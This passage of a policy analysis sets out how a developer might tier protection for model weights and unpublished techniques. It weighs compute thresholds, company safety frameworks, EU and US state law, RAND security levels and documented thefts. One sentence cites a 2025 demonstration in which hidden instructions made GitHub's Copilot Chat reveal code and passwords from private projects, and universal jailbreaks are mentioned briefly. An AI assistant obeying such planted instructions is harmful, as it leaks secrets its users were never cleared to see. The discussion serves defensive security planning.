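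### Other ways the numbers mislead

Training after the main run can change a model greatly while adding little to its total training compute. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the operations in the main run, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after that run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They expected such improvements to be gradual and unlikely to lift a model past rivals with many times its training compute. But they wrote before the release of the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on later training, so their forecast deserves less confidence now.

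A thief can also get better results from a model by using more compute to run it, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. A model as weak as GPT-4 might gain little from running on 100,000 times its normal compute, but the same paper includes a case in which results were still improving after a 10,000-fold increase. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of the existing training thresholds it compares count compute used after training.

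A regulator would struggle to set a threshold that counts the computing power used to run a model, because that depends on how each customer uses it. A developer protecting weights can account for it more easily, by testing the model with as much computing power as the most capable likely thief could obtain. That might be a few rented chips for a criminal gang or a data centre for a state.

Distillation causes a different problem because the smaller model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Model A's answers. The formula gives about 10²³ operations, a 250th of A's total, even though the small model may have learned some of A's most valuable skills. The European Commission's guidelines address this by adding the original model's compute to the total for distilled and compressed versions.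 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this requirement in connection with the lower threshold of 10²³ operations that the EU uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

Adding the original model's training compute to the distilled model's total prevents an undercount, but it overstates the danger if the distilled model has lost the original's most dangerous abilities. Larkfield can avoid both errors by following its default, which is to keep the distilled model in the original's tier until tests justify a change.

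A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many groups of parameters. If such a model had 600 billion parameters, used 30 billion of them for each token, and trained on 40 trillion tokens, its training compute would equal Model B's, but its file would be 20 times larger. Ranking by size would put it above Model A and ranking by compute would put it below, but neither ranking measures what the model can do.

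Specialist biology models can be dangerous even when trained with an amount of compute that would be trivial for a chatbot. Heim and Koessler say that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower threshold made sense, because there was little research on how such models improve with compute and many groups could afford to train one. A developer that builds a specialist biology model should therefore have biologists test it, even if the training run was too small to appear in its list of major training projects.

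### What small models can already do

Few studies have directly measured how well compute predicts dangerous abilities. Puri comes closest, using the scale of past campaigns to estimate the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been more than enough for any of the campaigns. Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters were good enough for these uses, and concedes that this is not fully proven. But other researchers have found that some models with only 7 billion parameters are more politically persuasive than a human control group.

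Lowering the thresholds enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop legitimate users. Puri found that ordinary work, such as spam detection and predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

Puri's findings matter more to governments than to a developer sorting its weights. Anyone can download the models in the study, so the replaceability ceiling would lower the score of any equivalent model at Larkfield. The small models that need strict protection are unreleased ones with a dangerous capability that no downloadable model has. Puri did not study such models or test whether small models could help anyone make a biological weapon.

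### Compute as a first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a 2024 paper by Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds. Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute predicts how many errors a model makes in training, those errors predict its abilities, and its abilities predict the danger, but each prediction is imprecise. But they argue that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold. In their view, compute should decide only which models to examine more closely, and tests of those models should then decide which protections they need. They compare this with US environmental assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigate further only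 if it does.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concluded that compute works best as an easy first screen and that lawmakers should not use it alone. But *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a split among researchers, in which one camp supports well-designed compute thresholds, another would avoid them, and a third would combine them with more direct measures of risk.

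A first filter may flag a harmless model, in which case the company wastes some time on tests and can then relax its precautions. It may also pass a dangerous model, which then goes untested and may get too little protection. Heim and Koessler address the first mistake well but the second less well. *The Closing Window* (2026) states that a threshold works only while the models developers can train below it remain harmless.

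Updating the threshold helps, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Growing budgets and cheaper chips push more models, including harmless ones, over a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. If regulators raised the EU threshold to keep their workload manageable, Model B would fall even further below it.

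The filter is still a reasonable choice for regulators, who can't test every model and often know little about how a company made one. A developer has far fewer models, knows how it trained them and employs people who can test them. Larkfield has only five entries for weights on its list, so it can test them all and doesn't need a filter to decide which ones to test.

Compute is more useful to a developer before training ends, when there is no finished model to test but the late checkpoints are already worth stealing. Larkfield can compare a planned run with a model it has already tested:

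Adjusted compute = planned compute × (yearly efficiency gain)^(years since the tested model)

If the result exceeds the tested model's compute, the new run should start in at least the same tier. If Larkfield had tested Model A before planning Model B, B's adjusted compute of 6.5 × 10²⁵ would have put it in A's tier from the first day. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a roughly tenfold margin for improvements made after the main run. With that margin, Larkfield would also start a run in A's tier if the run's adjusted compute were as low as 2.4 × 10²⁴. The formula doesn't work for distilled models or specialist biology models, which need a starting tier based on the parent model or the intended use.

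It is less clear whether reassuring test results should let Larkfield relax the protection of a very large model. Heim and Koessler think companies should have that option. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives tests of dangerous abilities the most weight in the upper tiers, but it treats compute as "a floor, not a ceiling" and assigns the highest tier that any measure indicates. Under that approach, a model from a huge training run would stay in a strict tier even if its abilities were disappointing.

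*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a reason for such caution: tests for dangerous abilities can miss problems nobody thought to look for. That worry is greatest for a model trained with far more compute than any before it, so Larkfield should keep such a model in the stricter tier until testers have fine-tuned it, given it plenty of computing power and still found nothing dangerous. If a model is well within the range Larkfield has already studied, ordinary test results are a good enough reason to move it down.

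## Which protection levels company frameworks and laws assign to model weights

Larkfield can test what a model is able to do, but it still has to decide how much protection that ability calls for. Most large developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and specify the protection a model needs once it crosses one. Larkfield can use these frameworks as precedents, though two of the most detailed differ by a full RAND level on the protection needed for a model that greatly speeds up AI research.

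The table compares seven companies. Google published its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The other rows describe documents from 2025: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so readers may want to check for newer versions of the 2025 documents before relying on those rows.

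| Company | Trigger | Protection for weights | Attackers in view | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation | Level 2+ | Insiders and well-funded groups without a state behind them | Less if comparable public models have weaker security, or if publishing the weights would do more good than harm |
| Google | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Level 3 | RAND's OC3 | As above |
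| Google | The model can replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Level 4 | RAND's OC4 | As above |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Individuals and fairly small teams | Expects to comply, without a guarantee |
| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | Well-funded, well-staffed groups | A recommendation to the industry, with no promise to follow it alone |
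| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically accelerates research | Roughly SL4 | Teams backed by leading states, and insiders with the most access | As above |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Its own "High" security standard | No RAND equivalent given | May ease safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |
| Meta | "High" or "critical" risk from cyberattacks or weapons | Access for a small team, plus defences against hacking | Not graded | Counts only what the model adds to existing means |
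| Microsoft | "High" risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | Enough to stop the attackers in the next column | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Measures for "critical" models still need development |
| Amazon | Critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Measures against unauthorised access | Not graded | No numbered level |
| xAI | None specific to security | Enough to stop the attackers in the next column | Motivated thieves without a state behind them | State attackers fall outside the stated aim |

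### Google's reasons for its levels

Google recommends only level 2+ for a model able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to manage a theft on the scale of RAND's OC3. It accepts, however, that theft of the model "could be highly damaging", because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

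This argument assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same. A terrorist group could instead buy weights that a crime syndicate stole, or obtain a stolen copy that an intelligence service lost control of. Google mentions leaks as a danger but does not explain why the weakness of the likely users would protect against one. Larkfield should therefore consider who could steal a model and pass it on, as well as who would misuse it.

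Level 2+ is also more demanding than its name suggests. Google starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-funded attackers outside government, roughly the attackers RAND meant SL3 to stop. These measures may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. Google does not claim that they would stop an OC3 attack. Level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from reaching the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen the data centre.

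For cyberattacks, Google concedes that well-funded states might want the model. It keeps the protection level at 2+ because defenders could use AI too and society could adapt after a theft. That is plausible for a software company that can repair a flaw within hours, but less so for a hospital that takes months to install an update. In the Epoch AI experiment on Firefox, the model worked from published security fixes, which protect only the people who have installed them.

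Google's manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory, concerns a model that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google thinks the harm would arrive more slowly and that social defences could work, so it again argues against security that would substantially hold back innovation.

Google raises the protection it asks for to level 3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development. A thief could use such a model to build stronger ones, with effects on society that may last. Google doesn't ask for a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's working systems, which would make the weights alone less useful. Level 4 applies when a model can do the whole job of any Google team working on AI capabilities. A thief with enough chips might then quickly develop models with far more dangerous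 abilities, so Google accepts the harm to innovation that comes with stricter protection.

Google recommends all of these levels as minimums for the whole field and says its own security may often exceed them. It also believes the levels will do little good unless every frontier developer adopts them.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each threshold, one for the industry and one for itself. The gap between them is widest for the most dangerous models.

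The first weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong argument that neither its products nor a theft of its weights would make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The precautions against "opportunistic theft" include central control over outside applications and software updates. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it adopted in 2025.

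The second threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. Such a team could also hire good hackers, so Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

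The third threshold, for automated research, also calls for roughly SL4. The recommendation includes protection against malicious insiders, who Anthropic says could include a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. An insider might alter the model instead of copying it, or use internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product.

Anthropic only later separated its recommendations from its promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment on the grounds that one careful company cannot make the world safe if it is the only one to stop.

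Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The warning fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but it does not help someone who took a job or supported the company because of the promise.

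Larkfield can use the two lists as an example for its own records, noting the protection level a model needs beside the level the company has committed to provide. If it recorded only the level it had committed to, it could be tempted to lower its estimate of the danger to match its budget.

### The 2025 standard

Anthropic introduced ASL-3 when it still tied each threshold to a fixed standard, and activated it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The security half of the standard covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use known methods against many targets at once, but not attacks by states that targeted Anthropic specifically.

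Shortly before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard in version 2.2 to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that its weapons scenario required many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any topic, than through theft. It believed the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much.

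But a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people that access. The argument therefore depends on such a theft being very unlikely, not on its being harmless. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders too, so a standard that doesn't cover the most capable insiders falls short of SL3 in that respect.

The policy's web page, which keeps earlier announcements, lists the measures Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and would need a colleague's approval and a hardware key. The company also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans were not binding, and the company described them only in outline.

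Anthropic no longer writes lists of required security controls for future models, because it found them "overly rigid". Under its new approach, a developer should instead argue that particular kinds of attacker could not use a theft to cause a catastrophe. This approach makes sense when methods of attack change every few months, but it also makes failures harder for outsiders to detect. They can check whether a company has installed a listed control more easily than they can judge whether an argument is strong enough.

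### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The new arrangement had its first serious test when Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing, dated 10 November 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

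A day earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the later one concerns where the research is heading, not a particular model. A model could also meet the threshold by replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, which the company said Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing.

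The observed acceleration was already near the threshold. Anthropic's August report put it at less than a factor of 2, and METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's numbers. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Acting on a forecast makes sense for protecting weights because benchmarks show faster progress only after a company has trained the models. By then, a thief may already have copied the late checkpoints. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

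Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights at this threshold at roughly SL4. For itself, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. These steps could make theft harder, but none commits Anthropic to reaching SL4 or to stopping training until it does. The 2025 version required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic intended as protection against theft by states, for a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically.

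Anthropic has made two promises about competitors that could still force a delay. First, if it has or will imminently have a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. Second, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its own safety, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. The reports placing both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 suggest that this condition does not hold either.

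In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the main training run for the company's next model would start in January instead of November. The main purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

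Anthropic concedes in the passage that its security in November was below the standard it wanted for the next generation, but it names no RAND level, so an outsider can't tell how much of the gap to SL4 it will close in six weeks. The order of events is still a good precedent. Larkfield should start a training run only when the defences for the run's starting tier are ready.

### The other five companies

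OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of its three categories. A High model in biology, for example, could help a novice with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI requires High models to have security controls that meet its own High standard. It had not yet written a standard for Critical models, so it committed to halting further development until it had specified one. These rules are clearer than those of Google and Anthropic, which mostly leave room for judgement. However, nobody can confidently translate the High standard into a RAND level.

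Meta restricts access according to risk. If a model would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic attack without fully enabling it, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. If the model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. At that level, Meta promises to prevent theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company following this text could therefore decide that the best available protection costs too much, even for its most dangerous model.

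Microsoft is more specific about attackers. It wants models with high-risk abilities to be safe from most cybercrime groups and from insiders, a goal similar to that of SL3. It promises the highest level of security for critical-risk models but concedes that the industry still has to develop that level. It would likely include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

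Amazon lists kinds of protection, such as secure computing environments and tests by hired attackers, but does not grade them. It is concerned that a thief with access to the weights could remove a model's guardrails. xAI's single security aim is to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state. This aim is easy to understand, but it applies equally to a harmless model and a very dangerous one.

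Google and Anthropic name a level designed to withstand ordinary state operations. None of the seven documents asks for SL5, the level designed to withstand top-priority ones, which fits RAND's finding that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. A developer whose model is valuable enough to attract a top-priority state operation will therefore find no precedent in these documents for protecting it at that level.

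### Exceptions for models that are no better than others

Google may lower its recommended level if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of other public models with weaker security. Separately, it may judge its security adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

The exception works like the replaceability ceiling when the comparable model is available to download, and the case for it is strong. But if the model belongs to a competitor with weak security, a thief would still have to steal it, so the exception rests only on a prediction that the thief would target the competitor instead.

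Better security at one company is worth having even if other companies do nothing, unless every thief moves to another target. Some thieves may do so, since a sensible thief picks the easiest target. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2% while the other risks stay the same, the combined chance falls to about 21%.

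The exception also lets each developer cite the developer with the weakest protection. If the three companies protected their models at levels 3, 2+ and 2, the first two could both cite the third and move down to level 2. If the third later cut its spending, the others could follow again, and each would still match the protection of similar models. Google makes this worse by stating that its levels work only if the whole field adopts them, because any company that declines then gives the rest a reason to do less.

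OpenAI's 2025 framework included a partial remedy. It allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable system without comparable ones, but only under these conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

The last condition prevents a company from lowering its safeguards to match its weakest competitor's, though they could still end up only slightly better. Anthropic relies more on procedure. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve its risk report, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it if a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard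 that is clearly better and that it could adopt at similar cost, though it might not delay a model to do so.

Larkfield avoids most of the problem because its replaceability scores already exclude models that a thief would have to steal. It should also compare models only on the ability that put its own model in a strict tier. For example, if that ability is designing pathogens, an open model that matches Larkfield's only at writing code doesn't justify weaker protection.

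### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

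In that chapter, signatories commit to setting a "security goal" that states which attackers their defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also reflect what the company's models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. Because the Code does not impose a RAND level, two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different goals, although each would have to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

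The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if it has already retired the product. It would still cover forgotten copies of Larkfield's two-year-old flagship model, such as one on a former partner's server.

However, a model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. This is narrower than Google's exception, since a competitor's poorly protected model does not count. It is also stricter than Larkfield's replaceability scale, which caps an old model's score once free models *nearly* match it. The old flagship could therefore belong in a low tier on Larkfield's scale while the commitment still applied to it.

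The exemption has the same problem as the abandoned US export rule, because a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. Under the safest reading, a company should claim the exemption only if the open model is at least as capable as its own in every area that could cause systemic risk. A single release can also remove the duty for many companies. If Moonshot published a model stronger than anything Larkfield had, Larkfield's obligation under this commitment would end that day, regardless of what Moonshot had done to make its model safe.

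### Three American state laws

According to GovAI, company frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This helps explain why the American laws require companies to describe their security without specifying how strong it must be.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they use cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The natural reading of "unreleased" covers any weights the company has not made public, including those of a model that millions of people use through a product.

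The law sets no minimum security level and doesn't specify which kinds of attackers a developer must defend against. A company that promised SL2 and delivered it would therefore comply, even though one that promised SL4 and reached SL3 might not. The state can at least enforce a developer's promises, but that gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

SB 53 is weaker still on reporting. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might have no duty under this provision to report it. A report made after someone was hurt would reach the authorities too late to be most useful.

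New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue figure. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have made theft of weights a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The shorter deadline helps with weight theft only if the law's definition of an incident covers it.

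Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could find that a company's defences fall short of its published framework. But passing the audit wouldn't show that the defences are strong enough for the model, since a company could pass easily if its framework promised little.

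Larkfield therefore can't derive its tiers from the law, but it can use the law to check that its published framework covers every set of closed weights and describes defences it really has.

### Assets without a level

Nearly all of these frameworks and laws assign levels only to weights, which can leave out other valuable assets. By Google's reasoning, if faster AI research depends on a company's workflows as well as its models, a thief would also want the code and know-how behind those workflows, but Google's framework assigns them no level.

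In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic intended to control access to training techniques as well as weights, divide its assets into compartments by type, and monitor who opened its most valuable intellectual property. It did not say how much protection each technique needed. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic recognises that some information in its risk reports is sensitive enough to restrict even among its own staff, but it again gives no scale of protection levels.

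The explanatory text of the EU AI Act suggests securing algorithms and datasets as well as weights and servers. However, the Code's exemption from its security commitment depends on the abilities of the finished model. A company whose best model is weaker than an open one could therefore be exempt while holding an unpublished technique that would improve models across the industry.

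## Placing algorithmic insights and source code

Company frameworks and laws rarely cover the know-how behind a model, so Larkfield has few precedents for placing its unpublished reinforcement-learning technique in a tier. The most detailed guidance comes from a July 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which sets out the insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

The study relies on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten contributed remotely, and RAND interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts rated whether attackers at each of RAND's five capacities could feasibly carry out each kind of attack, and whether defences could stop it. RAND then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted its lists of measures where a level looked too weak or needlessly strong.

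Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight. They took 38 from the 2024 study of weights and added six, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting a researcher to reveal information in friendly conversation. The experts worried most about attacks that work through people. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes more than the attacker's skill.

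RAND lists only one of the 20 panel members as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others specialised in security or intelligence work. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a thief might steal an idea than how much keeping it secret would slow down the people working on it.

### Three kinds of insight and six properties

RAND divides insights into three kinds. Training insights, such as new architectures and better ways of cleaning data, improve a model before or during its main training run. Post-training insights improve the model after that run, usually at low cost. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use, for example by compressing it.

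Larkfield's technique is a post-training insight, but that is not enough to choose a level for it, because the category includes both minor tuning tricks and methods that transform a model. The categories also overlap. RAND counts scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task) as an inference insight in the main text but lists it under post-training in an appendix.

Six properties that RAND identifies are more useful. The table applies them to Larkfield's technique.

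| Property | Question | Larkfield's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much would a thief have to copy? | The main idea fits on a page, so one person could memorise it |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | About 40 people who train models |
| Medium | Where is it? | In code, notes, conversations and memories |
| Observability | Could an outsider infer it from the product? | Rivals would notice better answers but not the cause |
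| Transferability | Does it work on other models? | Probably on most models trained with rewards |
| Useful life | How long will it stay valuable? | Perhaps a year, until a rival finds it or something better |

Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks. Transferability and useful life affect how much a thief gains from it, so they are more directly relevant to the choice of tier. A launch date is even easier to leak than Larkfield's technique, but that doesn't make it more valuable. Observability also affects how much a thief gains, because a rival that can infer a technique from the product doesn't need to steal it.

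Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. A developer may therefore decide an idea belongs in a strict tier and then find it can't meet the tier's standard because too many people already know it. The developer can sometimes reduce that number. Of the 40 people at Larkfield, perhaps ten need to understand why the technique works, while the rest only need to run a program that uses it. If Larkfield can't restrict an idea in this way, it may do better to assume the secret will last a few months and spend the money protecting something else.

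### One idea in several forms

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decided against writing one set of rules for each type of insight because an insight often exists in several forms at once. A thief who wanted a training recipe could copy the code, steal a document or get a developer to describe it, so rules designed for only one form would leave the others exposed.

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star, reports that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The intruder took details of the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI. Strong protection for the code and weights would not have kept those discussions secret. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal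 AI details in 2023 breach*, executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell law enforcement. The account comes from two people familiar with the incident, and it is not publicly known how useful the stolen details were.

An insight can have the same tier in all its forms but need different measures for each. Larkfield can encrypt the code and restrict access to the notes, but to protect what people remember, it has to rely on training, confidentiality agreements and careful exit interviews.

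A developer can still put different insights in different tiers despite RAND's objection. Larkfield could protect its reinforcement-learning technique at ISL3 and a minor way of speeding up its app at ISL2. A developer would only be making a mistake if it gave all post-training insights the same level.

AI tools may also hold an insight. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest code from a project that its user isn't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. If Larkfield lets an assistant read the training codebase, only people cleared for the technique should be able to use that assistant. The same applies to any internal model that Larkfield trains on the code.

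### What changes from ISL1 to ISL5

To illustrate the levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company with a secret training recipe that greatly reduces the compute it needs. Dr Chen, who works on a different team, has to decide which data to collect next and wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop.

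| Level | What changes | What Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | The company secures its logins, devices and messages, but has no compartments | The full recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | By custom, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | A summary, after Chen's manager asks the other team's leader |
| ISL3 | Formal labels, named compartments, access lists and monitoring | An edited summary through a logged channel, which triggers an alert because it is the first such transfer |
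| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and computers that block unauthorised copying | A summary that two people have approved, with a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers, with no network connection between compartments | A summary on a storage device, after a security officer has checked it |

At ISL1, a thief who steals any employee's password can read the recipe. At ISL2, a stolen password exposes only what that employee's team knows, but the boundary between teams depends on people's good judgement. At ISL3, the company's systems enforce the boundary and record an employee's repeated requests for other teams' secrets. At ISL4, an intruder who controls every server a team uses still lacks the keys needed to read the recipe. At ISL5, even a state has to mount a separate operation against each compartment, for instance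 by recruiting someone who works there.

The scenario shows how the levels are supposed to work but doesn't test whether they do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at ISL4 the intruder in Chen's systems would learn nothing about the recipe. That is a slight exaggeration, because the intruder would find the summary. They also don't consider whether a summary would be good enough for Chen's decision. A team that doesn't know exactly why Chen is asking might leave out the detail Chen needs, and at the higher levels getting an answer to a follow-up question could take days.

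For most companies, the hardest practical decision is whether to go from ISL2 to ISL3. ISL2 costs little, but it protects only against opportunistic attackers. ISL3 also aims to stop insiders and organised criminals. Under ISL3, staff may not use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable storage, and the company screens new employees and monitors unusual behaviour. RAND expects these rules to cause noticeable inconvenience, though it compares them to what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

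A theft at Google shows why a company might accept that inconvenience. The software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running models. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors said 105 of the documents were trade secrets. Ding had meanwhile started a company in China and told investors that it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

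In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

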